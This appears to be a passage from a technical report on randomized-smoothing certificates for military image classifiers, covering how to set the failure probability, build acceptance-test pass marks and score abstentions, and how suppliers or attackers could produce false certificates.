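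For a rougher but more realistic estimate, suppose that 12% of the pictures are dead heats, the share on which PREDICT abstained on ImageNet with 100 copies, and that the rest are clear. The expected number of sampling errors is then about 0.25 per shift. A model that mislabels 23% of pictures, as the one in the ImageNet experiment did, makes about 1,100 mistakes in the same shift. A targeting aid with fewer categories should do much better, but even a 1% error rate would produce 48 mistakes. A buyer who negotiates a strict α but accepts a loose accuracy requirement is therefore limiting the smaller source of error.

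An adversary can change this estimate by steering pictures toward a tie. The system will abstain on most of those pictures, but a larger share of all pictures will be at risk of a sampling error. The shift-level limit of N times α is safer for planning because it holds whatever the adversary does, provided the adversary doesn't know the noise in advance.

### The research convention or a hazard category

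Most later papers kept the α = 0.001 used by Cohen and colleagues, who didn't derive it from any application. Military safety engineering offers a different starting point in MIL-STD-882E, the US Department of Defense's standard practice for system safety, which rates each hazard by severity and probability. According to slides on the standard from NDIA, a US defence-industry association, the probability level "Improbable" generally means less than one in a million, and representative figures for a hazard's frequency or rate are generally preferable to purely verbal ratings.

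The standard's figure of one in a million can't be copied directly into the contract as α, because the standard rates a hazard over some amount of exposure, such as a flight hour or a service life, while α applies to one picture. α also limits a sampling error, which is only the first step towards a mishap.

A derivation has to convert the mishap risk the buyer will accept into a value of α. Suppose the buyer wants the chance that a sampling error leads to a mishap to stay below one in a million per shift. With 4,800 pictures per shift and no other safeguard, α must be about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰. If a human analyst and a second sensor would together catch 99 out of 100 such errors, 2 × 10⁻⁸ is enough. PREDICT with 100 copies would then need 78 votes to give an answer (82 without the safeguards), and would abstain on many pictures that it now answers. CERTIFY would need about 2.6 times as many copies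 (3.2 times without the safeguards) to reach the same maximum radius as at α = 0.001. The figure of 99 out of 100 is invented, and in a real derivation it would be the least reliable number, because analysts who trust an aid may catch far fewer of its errors.

The standard also treats software differently from hardware, so a small α is not enough by itself. According to NDIA slides on the standard's software steps, engineers first assess how much control the software has over a hazard. They combine that with the hazard's severity to get a criticality index, which determines the level of rigor, meaning how much analysis and testing the software must undergo. They reassess the risk only after completing that work, using its results. The failure probability of a smoothed classifier would be one piece of evidence in that process.

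A contract that borrows a probability level from MIL-STD-882E should name the edition, because the standard may be replaced. According to GlobalSpec's *MIL-STD-882E Change 1* (2023), the current edition dates from 27 September 2023. The Department of the Air Force's *DAFI91-202_AFMCSUP_AEDCSUP* (2026), a supplement dated 1 May 2026, still cites MIL-STD-882E. However, NDIA slides from 2024 describe a working group that had identified 62 gaps in the standard and a plan for a version F if the reviewers recommended one.

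The best argument for keeping α at 0.001 is that a buyer can compare a supplier's results with published ones only if both used the same α. The limited size of the test set also adds far more uncertainty than α does. Very small values of α imply a precision that nobody can check, because no test can confirm a failure rate of one in a billion by counting failures. A programming error is also far more likely than a failure that rare.

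Certificates used in the field have to hold up over thousands of pictures, which favors a smaller α, and the extra protection has little downside when the sample is large. Doubling the number of copies allows an α a thousand times smaller. It is reasonable to keep α at 0.001 for acceptance results, so that they remain comparable, and to use about 10⁻⁶ for certificates that somebody will act on. The case for a smaller α is weaker for PREDICT with small samples, because the operator would see more abstentions on every shift to prevent errors that were already rare.

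### Flawed random number generators

The proof assumes that the noise is Gaussian and that each copy gets its own independent draw. Computers usually produce noise with a deterministic program that turns a starting value, the seed, into numbers that look random. If that program is faulty, the proof no longer guarantees that the failure probability is at most α.

Dahiya, Shumailov and Anderson (2023), in *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards*, sabotaged such a generator. In their military example, an analyst uses smoothing to detect enemy tanks in satellite pictures, and an attacker controls the cloud service that supplies the noise. The attacker can inflate the radius to make the analyst trust a false detection, or shrink it until the analyst gives up on a real one.

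Their most effective attack changed only the bit that sets each noise value's sign. In its strongest setting, every value became positive, so the noise always brightened the picture. They certified 500 CIFAR-10 pictures with 10,000 copies each at α = 0.001. Among the pictures that kept the same label, the attack inflated the radius by more than half for 28%, and by a factor of 81 for one picture, which presumably had a tiny radius to start with. For about 55% of the pictures, the new radius was smaller than the true one or at most 10% larger.

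They ran a widely used set of randomness tests from NIST, the US standards institute, with its default settings, and the tests failed to detect the sabotage. They also say that a tester watching the model's accuracy would notice nothing, but this is doubtful for the strongest setting. That setting produces the same noise as an experiment in which they swapped the distribution openly, where the number of correct labels fell from 374 to 314 out of 500. A weaker setting, which flipped the sign less often, inflated the radius by more than half for only 9% of the pictures and is probably much harder to spot.

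The attack requires access to the generator, which is plausible given the history of Dual EC DRBG, a generator that the US National Security Agency promoted as a standard. Dahiya and colleagues recount that RSA, a security company, made it the default in its encryption library even though researchers suspected a backdoor. A military buyer can remove most of this risk during acceptance by generating the noise on its own machines. The product is harder to protect in service, because the supplier's software or a cloud provider may generate the noise.

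A milder fault can arise without an attacker if a product restarts from the same seed for each picture. Every picture then gets identical noise, so errors on similar pictures are no longer independent. An adversary who learns the seed can also design a picture to win the vote on the noisy copies that seed produces. The guarantee doesn't cover that case, because it requires the picture to be chosen before the noise is generated.

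### Floating-point error

Computers round numbers to a limited number of digits. Voráček and Hein show that this rounding alone can produce false certificates almost every time, rather than with a probability of 0.001.

When a computer adds noise to a pixel value, rounding leaves a trace of the original value in the sum. Voráček and Hein built a base classifier that looks for this trace. It subtracts a chosen number a from the noisy value, adds a back and checks whether the result exactly equals the noisy value. The check succeeds on essentially every noisy copy if the original pixel value was a, but on only about 46% of copies if it was 0. With a = 210/255, σ = 0.5 and 100,000 copies, the votes at a look unanimous, and the Clopper–Pearson bound certifies a radius of 1.9. Yet the smoothed classifier gives the opposite answer at 0, which is only about 0.8 away.

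Voráček and Hein applied the same trick to whole pictures. They constructed a two-class classifier with a certified accuracy of 100% on 1,000 CIFAR-10 test pictures at a radius of 3, although each of those pictures has an adversarial perturbation no longer than 1. A dishonest supplier could combine this classifier with an ordinary network, so that the product produces fake certificates on the test set and behaves normally on all other pictures. Voráček and Hein compare this to the car makers whose diesel engines detected laboratory tests and cut their emissions during them. Inspecting the architecture wouldn't necessarily expose the fraud, because standard network layers can check for the test pictures.

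The trick depends on knowing the test pictures in advance, so a secret test set prevents it. Voráček and Hein also provide a corrected smoothing procedure for inputs with whole-number values, such as digital pictures. It needs only a source of fair coin flips and adds almost no computing time. On the ordinary classifiers they tried, the corrected certificates were very similar to the usual ones, so an honest supplier loses almost nothing by using the procedure and would find it hard to justify refusing.

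The certificate also assumes that the base classifier treats each copy independently of earlier ones, which matters when the supplier delivers a sealed product. A model that stores its inputs could return one label for its first million calls and a different one afterwards, and a tester could not detect this from the vote. The tester can guard against it by restarting the model between batches and shuffling together copies of different pictures.

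### Changed conditions and other perturbations

Fog, a new sensor or an unfamiliar paint scheme can lower the model's accuracy without affecting α. Certificates issued in the field stay valid, but more of their labels may be wrong. Retraining the model creates a new base classifier, so any radius calculated before the update no longer applies, even for the same picture.

A smaller α also gives no protection against perturbations that the certificate doesn't cover. In the tank scenario of Dahiya and colleagues, the analyst uses smoothing partly to counteract camouflage paint. Paint that visibly changes a vehicle will normally alter the image by more than any radius in the tables above, and a sticker or a rotation can too. An adversary who knows the radius can use it to decide where to search for adversarial pictures. Dahiya and colleagues cite an attack that searched only beyond the certified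 radius and found such pictures more successfully than the best earlier attacks.

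## From certified images to a pass mark for a test set

A contract figure such as "49% certified at radius 0.5" comes from a count, for instance 245 certified images out of 500. Each certificate is computed using random noise, so a few of the 245 may be false. The 500 images are also only a sample, and another 500 would give a different count. In this example, allowing for false certificates lowers the figure by about one percentage point, and allowing for sampling variation lowers it by nearly four.

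### False certificates in the count

Cohen and colleagues deal with the noise in their Theorem 6. Let m be the number of test images and Y the number that CERTIFY labels correctly with a radius of at least r. An image should not count toward Y if the smoothed classifier's answer is wrong or changes within r. CERTIFY counts each such image with probability at most α, so on average it counts at most αm by mistake, which is 0.5 when m = 500 and α = 0.001.

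An unlucky run can let in more than the average. Bernstein's inequality, a standard limit on how far a sum of independent random quantities strays from its mean, gives the extra allowance. The true certified accuracy on the test set is then at least

(Y/m − α − √(2α(1 − α) ln(1/ρ) / m) − ln(1/ρ) / (3m)) / (1 − α),

where ρ is the chance that the whole bound fails. For 245 of 500 images and α = ρ = 0.001, the numerator is 0.4900 − 0.0010 − 0.0053 − 0.0046 = 0.4791. Dividing by 0.999 gives 0.4796, or about 48.0%, which means at least 240 of the 500 images.

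Bernstein's inequality is a little loose at this size. An exact binomial calculation shows that the chance of five or more false certificates is at most about 0.02%, so a tester can subtract four images and guarantee 241.

Cohen and colleagues plotted accuracy with and without the correction for 500 ImageNet images and called the difference negligible. That is fair when comparing research methods, since every method loses about the same amount, but the difference can decide whether a supplier meets a pass mark. A supplier with 245 certificates passes a contract that requires 49% before the correction but fails one that requires 49% after it, which takes about 250. Rounding matters nearly as much, because a published "49%" from 500 images could be any count from 243 to 247. The contract should therefore give the pass mark as a number of images and state whether the correction applies.

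A smaller α solves this problem. At α = 10⁻⁶, the chance that even one of 500 certificates is false is at most 0.05%, so the tester can count all of them. This doesn't require a second run, because the same votes yield a radius at each value of α. The tester can report both counts and apply the pass mark to the one at 10⁻⁶.

### The limited number of images

Theorem 6 covers only the 500 images in the test. A buyer cares more about the images the product will process later. The test set is a random sample of those images, just as the noisy copies are a random sample of all possible noise, so the Clopper–Pearson bound works here too, with certified images in place of votes. With 245 of the 500 images certified, the one-sided 95% lower bound on the certified share of the wider population is 45.2%.

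Allowing for false certificates moves this bound by only about 0.05 percentage points. An image that shouldn't be certified gets a certificate with probability at most α, so the rate at which CERTIFY issues certificates overstates the true rate by at most 0.1 percentage points. A buyer who bases the pass mark on the wider population can therefore largely ignore Theorem 6.

The bound requires test images drawn at random. Cohen and colleagues took every hundredth image from ImageNet's validation set, which has 50 images in each of 1,000 classes. If the list is sorted by class, their sample covers only half the classes. A buyer should draw the images at random from a pool that the supplier hasn't seen.

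A confidence bound computed from a test set does not cover images from a different source. The National Research Council's *Reliability Growth* (2015), a study of US defence testing, found that reliability estimates from developmental tests are often optimistic about operational conditions. Likely reasons include highly trained users and the absence of enemy countermeasures. For similar reasons, images collected on a test range could easily make a targeting aid look better than it would perform in the field.

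### Buyer's risk and seller's risk

Testing a product on a limited sample can lead to two mistakes. Buyer's risk is the chance of accepting a product that falls short, and seller's risk is the chance of rejecting one that is good enough. Defence documents usually call these consumer's and producer's risk. With a fixed number of images, a stricter pass mark lowers the buyer's risk and raises the seller's.

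The National Research Council criticises two simple rules for comparing a test result with a requirement. Under one of them, the product passes only if the whole confidence interval lies above the requirement. With a requirement of 49%, 500 images and a one-sided 95% bound, the pass mark is 264 images, and a model whose true rate is exactly 49% fails about 95% of the time.

The other rule passes the product if the interval includes the requirement. A model with a true rate of 45% then passes about 45% of the time with 500 images and about 82% with 100. The supplier gains from a smaller test because it gives a wider interval, which is more likely to include the requirement.

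The council prefers that the buyer also name the lowest level at which the product would still be worth having, and compare the lower confidence bound with that level. Suppose the target is 49% and the lowest acceptable level is 45%. The product passes if its 95% lower bound is at least 45%, which keeps the buyer's risk at or below 5%. The table shows how often models with true rates of 47% and 49% would pass.

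| Images | Certificates needed | Passes if true rate is 47% | Passes if true rate is 49% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 244 (48.8%) | 22% | 55% |
| 1,000 | 477 (47.7%) | 34% | 80% |
| 2,000 | 938 (46.9%) | 54% | 97% |
| 5,000 | 2,309 (46.2%) | 88% | over 99.9% |

With 500 images, a supplier who delivers exactly what the buyer asked for fails almost half the time. The model would need a true rate of about 51.6% to pass nine times in ten. A sensible supplier would either build in that margin and charge for it, or ask for a larger test.

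The parties can also choose the two risks first and work out the test from them. To hold the buyer's risk to 5% at a true rate of 45% and the seller's risk to 10% at 49%, they need about 1,400 images and a pass mark of 662. At 110 seconds per image, the test takes 43 hours on one graphics card. Halving the gap between the two true rates roughly quadruples the number of images.

If computing time is scarce, the tester should reduce the number of noisy copies per image before reducing the number of images. With 10,000 copies per image instead of 100,000, certifying 5,000 images takes about 15 hours, the same as 500 images at the full count. At σ = 0.25, this raises the share of votes an image needs for a radius of 0.5 only slightly, from about 97.9% to 98.2%. Using fewer copies doesn't help when the buyer lacks labelled images, which may well be a tighter limit than computing time for military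 targets.

### What defence reliability tests use

Reliability testers have faced the same trade-off for decades, but they measure hours or miles of use instead of counting images. The Pentagon's test office, DOT&E, sets no default levels of risk. Its *Reliability Test Planning Guidance* asks programmes to justify their risks based on their own circumstances and to draw an operating characteristic curve, which plots the chance of passing against the product's true reliability. Each row of the table above gives two points on such a curve.

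Defence tests commonly accept more risk than the 5% that statisticians often use. Course slides from IDA (2016), a research centre that advises the Pentagon, sort operational tests by whether they can demonstrate reliability with 80% confidence and 80% power, meaning a 20% buyer's risk and a 20% seller's risk. In the UK, SARS's *Applied R&M Manual for Defence Systems* gives 5% to 20% as the typical range for the seller's risk in tests of availability (the share of time equipment is ready for use).

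Actual tests can be harsher on sellers. In one DOT&E example with the buyer's risk held at 10%, the seller's risk is 58% for a 7,780-mile test that allows one failure, and still 32% for an 18,550-mile test that allows five. Combining the test with earlier data in a Bayesian analysis cuts the mileage by more than half in the same example. This approach is less attractive for a smoothed classifier if the earlier data are the supplier's own results, because the supplier may have selected which results to share.

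The 80/80 benchmark is quite easy to meet in smoothing. With levels of 45% and 49%, testing 500 images with a pass mark of 235 gives a buyer's risk of just under 20% and a seller's risk of about 17%. But reliability testers accept such high risks largely because driving a vehicle thousands of miles is expensive. Certifying another thousand images takes about 31 hours of computing, so a buyer with enough labelled images has little reason to accept a one-in-five chance of passing a poor model.

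A contract clause that says only "α = 0.1" is ambiguous, because SARS's *Reliability Demonstration Plans* uses α for the seller's risk, while smoothing papers use it for the failure probability of a certificate. The American guidance may also be out of date, because DoD's *Test and Evaluation Master Plans and Test and Evaluation Strategies* (2024) cancelled a later version of the guidebook that the DOT&E text comes from.

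### Retesting after a failure

A 5% buyer's risk applies to one test. If a model has a 5% chance of passing each test and the supplier can try ten independent tests, the model passes at least one with probability 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. With three tests, the chance is 14%.

The contract can allow retests if it divides the 5% among the attempts in advance. The division described earlier for repeated checks of the votes works here too, with half for the first attempt and a sixth for the second. With 500 new images each time, the pass mark would be 248 on the first attempt and 253 on the second, compared with 244 for a single test, so allowing a retest makes the first attempt slightly harder to pass.

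A retest needs new images as much as it needs the higher mark. If the tester reruns the same images with new noise, the count will barely change, so an unaltered model gains little. But the supplier could learn which images failed and tune the model to them. The second score would then measure that tuning and would be a poor guide to how the model performs on images in the field.

If the supplier runs ten tests and reports only the best, the buyer faces the same 40% risk without knowing it. The National Research Council wants testers to report every failure, and to document any decision to remove one from the data and open that decision to review. The same rule should cover images that a supplier wants to drop as blurred or mislabelled. In the example, removing 25 failures would raise the result from 245 out of 500 (49%) to 245 out of 475 (51.6%).

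### Stopping a test early

Under a fixed plan, the tester certifies an agreed number of images and checks the result once. With an ordinary confidence bound, checking earlier and stopping if the model is passing amounts to retesting, because each check gives the model another chance to pass. If the tester checks a 95% bound after every 100 images, up to 500, a model with a true rate of exactly 45% passes roughly one time in eight instead of one in twenty. Adding images when the model just misses breaks the guarantee in the same way as adding noisy copies until a picture passes.

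*Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* applies its betting method to noisy copies, but the method also works for whole test sets. The imaginary gambler starts with a stake of 1 and bets that the true rate is 49%, at odds that are fair if it is 45%. Each certified image multiplies the stake by 0.49/0.45, or about 1.09, and each uncertified one by 0.51/0.55, or about 0.93. If the true rate is 45% or less, the stake has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, so the buyer can accept the model as soon as it does. If the true rate is 49% or more, the stake has at most a 10% chance of ever falling to 0.1, so the buyer can reject the model then.

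This test has the same two risks as the fixed plan of 1,400 images but usually ends sooner. On average it needs about 770 images for a 49% model, 640 for a 45% model and 1,070 for a 47% model. Some tests will run past 1,400 images, so the contract should set a maximum and fail any model that hasn't passed by then. This protects the buyer but somewhat raises the seller's risk of having a good model rejected. A confidence sequence gives a new interval after every image and limits the chance that any of the intervals is ever wrong. To build one, the tester plays the same kind of game against every possible rate and discards each rate at which the stake has ever reached 20. The parties can then stop whenever they like and still quote a valid lower bound.

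The National Research Council has reservations about sequential methods in operational tests because of practical constraints. For instance, scorers may have to wait until someone knows the cause of a failure. Certification has less of this problem, because a computer can immediately compare the label and radius with the requirement. But the images have to arrive in random order, or a supplier could put the easy ones first.

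### Video frames and mixed conditions

All of these calculations assume that the images are independent, but frames from one video are not. If a model certifies a truck in one frame, it will very probably certify the same truck a tenth of a second later. Theorem 6 still holds if every frame gets fresh noise, because it depends only on the noise, but the bound for the wider population can be badly wrong.

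If each clip supplies k frames and the results within a clip have correlation c, statisticians count N frames as about N/(1 + (k − 1)c) independent images. For example, 5,000 frames from 50 clips of 100 frames each are equivalent to about 99 independent images at a correlation of 0.5, and only about 460 at 0.1. A supplier could therefore advertise a 5,000-image test that is weaker than the 500-image one. The easiest remedy is to use one random frame per clip. If the buyer wants to use every frame, the analysis should treat the clip as the unit, and the contract should specify the number of clips.

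An average across conditions can hide poor performance in one of them. A model that certifies 68% of daytime images and 30% of night images scores 49% on an equal mix. The National Research Council warns against pooling such results and recommends separate estimates where failure rates clearly differ. A buyer who needs the product at night should set a minimum for night images and include enough of them in the test set to check it. Testing three conditions with the same two levels and the same risks would take about 1,400 images per condition.

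### Several radii at once

One run of CERTIFY gives one radius for each image, so a single test produces certified accuracy at every radius. Cohen and colleagues note that their corrected curve holds "pointwise", meaning that ρ limits the chance of error at each radius separately. The exact count covers all radii together, because a certificate can be false at any radius only if the lower bound on that image's vote is too high. The chance of five or more such errors among 500 images is still about 0.02%, so subtracting four images corrects the whole curve.

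The risk from luck in the choice of images depends on what the contract requires. If the product must pass at all of four radii, the buyer's risk stays at 5%, because a product that falls short at one radius still has to pass there. The seller's chance of passing may fall, however. If it is 90% at each radius, it is between 60% and 90% for all four together. If the product need only pass at one of the four, or the seller chooses which radius to quote afterwards, the buyer's risk can rise to as much as 20%. It will usually be lower because the results overlap, as an image certified at 1.0 also counts at 0.5.

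A buyer who wants to read any point off the curve can use the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, which gives one margin that holds at all radii simultaneously. For 500 images at 95% confidence, that margin is 5.5 percentage points, so a measured 49% supports a claim of about 43.5%. If the contract names a single radius beforehand, the margin is 3.8 points.

### Choosing the noise level afterwards

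Cohen and colleagues trained ImageNet models at three noise levels and reported the best result for each radius. At radius 0.5, the models with σ = 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0 scored 49%, 46% and 38%. Only the σ = 1.0 model could certify anything at radius 2.0, where it scored 19%. A contract that copied the best result at each radius would therefore require both 49% at radius 0.5 and 19% at radius 2.0, which no single model in the paper achieved.

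This is hard to see in their summary table, which lists the 19% under σ = 0.5, with a clean accuracy of 57%. That can't be right, because the largest radius that 100,000 copies can certify at σ = 0.5 is about 1.9, which is below 2.0. Their detailed results show that the 19% was obtained at σ = 1.0, where clean accuracy is 44%. The 57% given for radius 2.0 in the comparison table above should therefore also be 44%.

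Choosing the winner after seeing the scores also favours models that scored well by chance. If three models all have true rates of 45% and the supplier submits whichever scores best on the buyer's 500 images, the buyer's risk can rise from 5% to nearly 15%. Raising the pass mark from 244 to 250 brings it back under 5%. A simpler solution is to make the supplier choose σ on its own images and name it before the test, so that the buyer tests only one model and the ordinary pass mark applies.

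The supplier also cannot keep all three models and count an image as certified if any of them certifies it. A certificate covers only the smoothed classifier that produced it, and changing σ changes that classifier. If the product uses several noise levels in service, the test must include the rule that picks one for each image, and the certificate must hold for the whole system, including that rule.

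## Ways to count abstentions in a contract score

A test of a classifier that can abstain produces counts of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions. A pass mark usually applies to a single number, so the contract has to specify how to treat the abstentions. That rule can determine which of two settings of the same model scores higher on the same images.

### One model, two rankings

Suppose two suppliers offer the ImageNet classifier of Cohen and colleagues, and both run PREDICT at σ = 0.25. One uses 100 noisy copies per image. It classifies 65% of images correctly and 23% incorrectly, and abstains on 12%. The other uses 10,000 copies. It classifies 69% correctly and 30% incorrectly, and abstains on 1%.

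If abstentions count as errors, the 10,000-copy product scores higher, 69% to 65%. If the tester leaves abstentions out, the 100-copy product scores higher, with 65 right out of 88 answers (73.9%) against 69 out of 99 (69.7%).

The contract can also charge each abstention a fraction c of the cost of an error. Per 100 images, the 100-copy product then costs as much as 23 + 12c errors, and the 10,000-copy product as much as 30 + c. These are equal at c = 7/11, or about 0.64, and the 100-copy product is cheaper at any lower c. (Cohen and colleagues rounded to whole percentages, so the true break-even point could be anywhere from about 0.55 to 0.73.)

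The table shows the result of each rule for all three sample counts in the experiment. The last two columns are measured in errors per 100 images, so lower is better.

| Copies (n) | Accuracy, abstentions as errors | Accuracy among answers only | Cost at c = 0.2 | Cost at c = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 65% | 73.9% | 25.4 | 32.6 |
| 1,000 | 68% | 70.8% | 28.8 | 31.2 |
| 10,000 | 69% | 69.7% | 30.2 | 30.8 |

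The larger sample gives 11 more answers per 100 images, and 7 of them are wrong, so the break-even point is where an abstention is 7/11 as bad as an error. A buyer should want the extra answers only if an abstention is worse than that.

Leaving abstentions out of the score has the same effect as counting each one as a fraction of an error, equal to the product's error rate among its answers. That fraction is about 0.26 for the 100-copy product and 0.30 for the 10,000-copy one. A less accurate product therefore gets a larger penalty per abstention, though nobody has chosen either value.

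The right value of c depends on what happens after an abstention. If an analyst can look at the image again within a minute, 0.64 is probably far too high. If the image may show an incoming threat and there is no time for a second look, abstaining could be nearly as bad as giving a wrong answer.

### Chow's rule

The buyer's choice of c determines the best point at which to abstain. Chow derived this point in work from 1957 and 1970, which *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019) credits with starting the formal analysis of the problem.

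Suppose the most likely label for an image has probability q of being right, and an abstention counts as c errors. Answering produces 1 − q errors on average, so the classifier should answer if q is above 1 − c and abstain otherwise. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives the rule in this form for any number of classes and lets c vary from one input to the next, so a buyer could set a higher c for images that need an immediate decision.

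At c = 0.2, the classifier answers only if the label has more than an 80% chance of being right. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the classifier doesn't need the exact probability, because 88% and 96% lead to the same decision. With only two classes, the likelier one always has a probability of at least one half, so the classifier should never abstain when c is 0.5 or more.

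Military errors are seldom equally serious. Suppose calling a friendly vehicle hostile is ten times as bad as calling a hostile one friendly, and an abstention is 0.2 times as bad as the lesser error. The same reasoning then gives two thresholds. The aid should report "hostile" only if the probability that the vehicle is hostile exceeds 98%, and "friendly" only if it is below 20%. Otherwise, it should abstain.

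*Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) argues that Chow's rule is optimal only if these probabilities are known exactly, and that in practice nobody knows them exactly. The vote in randomized smoothing doesn't supply them, because a 95% vote for "truck" doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that the vehicle is a truck.

A supplier can get closer to Chow's rule by adding a second threshold. The supplier uses a separate calibration set of labelled images to measure how often the top label is right at each level of the vote, then makes the product abstain wherever that rate is below 1 − c. This doesn't weaken the guarantee behind α, because extra abstentions can't produce a wrong answer. But the measured rates apply only to images like those in the calibration set, and an adversary who can influence the vote can make them misleading.

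### A coverage floor and an error cap

Many buyers will be unable to choose a value for c, because it is hard to weigh the few minutes of an analyst's time that an abstention may take against the deaths that an error may cause. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) describes an alternative for cases where the two losses are measured in different units. The buyer caps the error rate among the answers, and the best classifier is the one with the highest coverage under that cap.

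The buyer can also cap the abstention rate and ask for the fewest errors. According to *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate*, this suits cases where the bottleneck is how fast someone can process the abstained inputs, such as when an analyst has limited time per shift. *MOBA* (2019) notes that minimising expected cost requires knowing the costs of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, while capping abstentions requires knowing only the costs of the different errors. If all errors cost the same, the supplier minimises the error rate.

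An acceptance test can use both limits as pass marks. Suppose the contract requires coverage of at least 90% and an error rate of at most 30% among the answers. With 100 copies, the ImageNet classifier fails on coverage (88%), and with 10,000 it just fails on errors (30.3%). With 1,000 copies it passes, at 96% coverage and 29.2% errors. If the contract instead required 85% coverage and at most 28% errors, only the 100-copy version would pass. (The confidence bounds for a test set apply to each limit, but the error rate rests on fewer images because the abstentions drop out.)

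Setting two limits still implies some weighting of abstentions against errors. If a supplier can meet the error cap only by abstaining on images where the label has a 90% chance of being right, the buyer is in effect treating an abstention as no worse than a tenth of an error. The buyer can ask what thresholds the supplier used and check whether the implied weighting makes sense. If it doesn't, one of the limits is probably set at the wrong level.

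### Non-declarations in target recognition

Researchers in automatic target recognition faced this problem long before randomized smoothing. They call an abstention a non-declaration. In March 2005, two students at the Air Force Institute of Technology (AFIT), both advised by Kenneth Bauer, completed research on non-declarations and took different approaches to penalizing them.

Mindrup's master's thesis, *An Investigation of the Effects of Correlation and Autocorrelation in Classifier Fusion* (2005), adds a "non-declared" class to a system that combines several sensors. Its cost function covers both misclassifications and non-declarations. Each classifier has an "indifference window", a range of results with a high probability of error, within which it doesn't declare. This window is much like the band between the two thresholds in the example of friendly and hostile vehicles. Mindrup tested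 the method on computer-generated data, so the results are only a rough guide to how it would work in the field.

Laine's doctoral dissertation, *Optimization of Automatic Target Recognition with a Reject Option* (2005), expresses the buyer's preferences as constraints instead of explicit costs. It maximises the true positive rate, adjusted for the time the system takes, by choosing the rule for combining sensors, the threshold for calling something a target and the thresholds for not declaring. *A mathematical framework to optimize ATR systems with non-declarations and sensor fusion* (2008) takes much the same approach, on the grounds that the cost of mistaking friendly for hostile vehicles may be high but is difficult to quantify. Laine found that performance depended on the maximum allowable rejection level and the acceptable error rates, which correspond closely to a coverage floor and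 an error cap.

Laine's constraints also cover both "horizontal" and "vertical" error rates, which would be useful in a contract for a smoothed classifier. Suppose a test contains 100 tanks and 900 other vehicles, and an aid labels 80 of the tanks and 45 of the others as "tank". An engineer reads across the row of true tanks and finds that the aid recognised 80% of them. An operator who sees the label "tank" needs to read down the column of "tank" labels, where only 80 of the 125, or 64%, are right. If one vehicle in 100 is a tank instead of one in ten, the same aid still recognises 80% of tanks, but only about 14% of its "tank" labels are right. A cap on errors among the answers therefore means little unless the contract also states the mix of vehicles in the test. The buyer may want a separate cap for each label.

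The other is the inclusion of time. A smoothed classifier could run 100 copies on every image and go on to 10,000 only for the 12% on which it abstains. At the speeds Cohen and colleagues measured, it would average about 2 seconds per image instead of 15 and finish with nearly the same counts as the 10,000-copy product. A score that ignores time would treat the two products as equal. (The supplier would have to divide α between the two runs.)

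Laine also compared systems by the percentage of threshold settings that satisfied all the constraints. A product that meets the contract only within a narrow range of settings could easily fall short after a small change in the sensor or scenery, so a buyer might reasonably prefer a slightly less accurate product that meets it at more settings.

### How a supplier could exploit each rule

If abstentions count as errors, a supplier loses nothing by guessing instead of abstaining. Setting α to 1 turns abstention off, because every vote then passes PREDICT's test. For the 100-copy product, this would probably raise the score from 65% to nearly 69%. It would also remove the guarantee that answers match those of the smoothed classifier, so the supplier would score better by disabling a safety feature. The contract can prevent this by fixing α, but the supplier would still have no reason to add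 a useful second threshold.

A rule that leaves abstentions out is much easier to exploit. A supplier can reduce the number of copies to 11, the smallest sample with which PREDICT can answer at α = 0.001. PREDICT then answers only when all 11 copies get the same label. Such a product would need less computation and would probably score higher than 73.9%, because it would answer only the easiest images. In the extreme case, a product that answers one image in 500 and gets it right scores 100%. No contract should use this rule without a coverage floor.

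A fixed penalty per abstention can favor a product that never answers. At c = 0.2, such a product scores 20 errors per 100 images, which is better than any of the three ImageNet settings in the table. More generally, it scores better than any classifier whose error rate among its answers exceeds c. The contract therefore needs a pass mark well below c, since otherwise a supplier could pass with a product that never answers.

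The two-part rule is harder to cheat, but a supplier that comfortably meets one limit can use the slack to meet the other. The 100-copy ImageNet product has 88% coverage and needs 90%. The supplier can reach that floor by having the product guess on another 2% of images. Even if every guess is wrong, the error rate rises only from 26.1% to 27.8%, still under the 30% cap. The product now passes but gives the buyer more wrong answers. It is debatable whether this is cheating, because the contract required exactly that coverage. A buyer who objects to the result can lower the error cap.

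A supplier can also concentrate abstentions on the images that matter most to the buyer. If 8% of test images show tanks under camouflage nets, a product could abstain on all of them and still reach 90% coverage. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* proposes a model with separate limits on the abstention rate for each of two classes. A contract can similarly set separate limits for each type of vehicle and for difficult conditions such as night or partial cover.

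Discarding abstentions can do more damage inside the vote. Some systems throw away noisy copies that the base classifier is unsure about and calculate the vote share from the rest. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar, 2026) shows that putting this share into the ordinary radius formula can produce a false certificate. Suppose a system discards 90% of the copies and one label gets 90% of the remaining votes. Only 9% of all the copies were both kept and given that label. At σ = 0.25, the ordinary formula would use the 90% share and give a radius of 0.32. If one rival got all the other remaining votes, the correct radius is only about 0.12.

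The error arises because moving the image also changes how many copies pass the filter, and the ordinary proof does not account for this. In their simplest example, the classifier keeps only copies on which it is more than 90% confident, and the ordinary formula gives a radius of 0.19 for an input only 0.1 from the point where the label changes. They also examined a filter released by other researchers and found verified label changes inside radii calculated this way. Some filters are harmless, including any that keeps a fixed convex region of inputs (one without dents or holes). For any fixed filter, the tester can get a valid certificate by keeping the discarded copies in the total, which requires no extra runs of the model. A buyer should therefore ask for both the number of copies drawn and the number counted.

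### Abstaining on manipulated images

The abstentions discussed so far have been on clean images, where the buyer has good reason to expect an answer. Opinions differ more about images that an adversary has altered. *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* (Chen, Raghuram and colleagues, 2023) describes a group of studies that treat rejecting any altered input as a valid decision. Under that rule, a classifier fails only if it mislabels or rejects the clean image, or if some alteration within the allowed size makes it return a wrong label.

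There is a reasonable case for counting the rejection of an attacked image as correct. The attacker wanted a wrong label and didn't get one, and a rejection can prompt somebody to inspect the image. A classifier also can't pass by rejecting everything, since rejections of clean images still count as errors.

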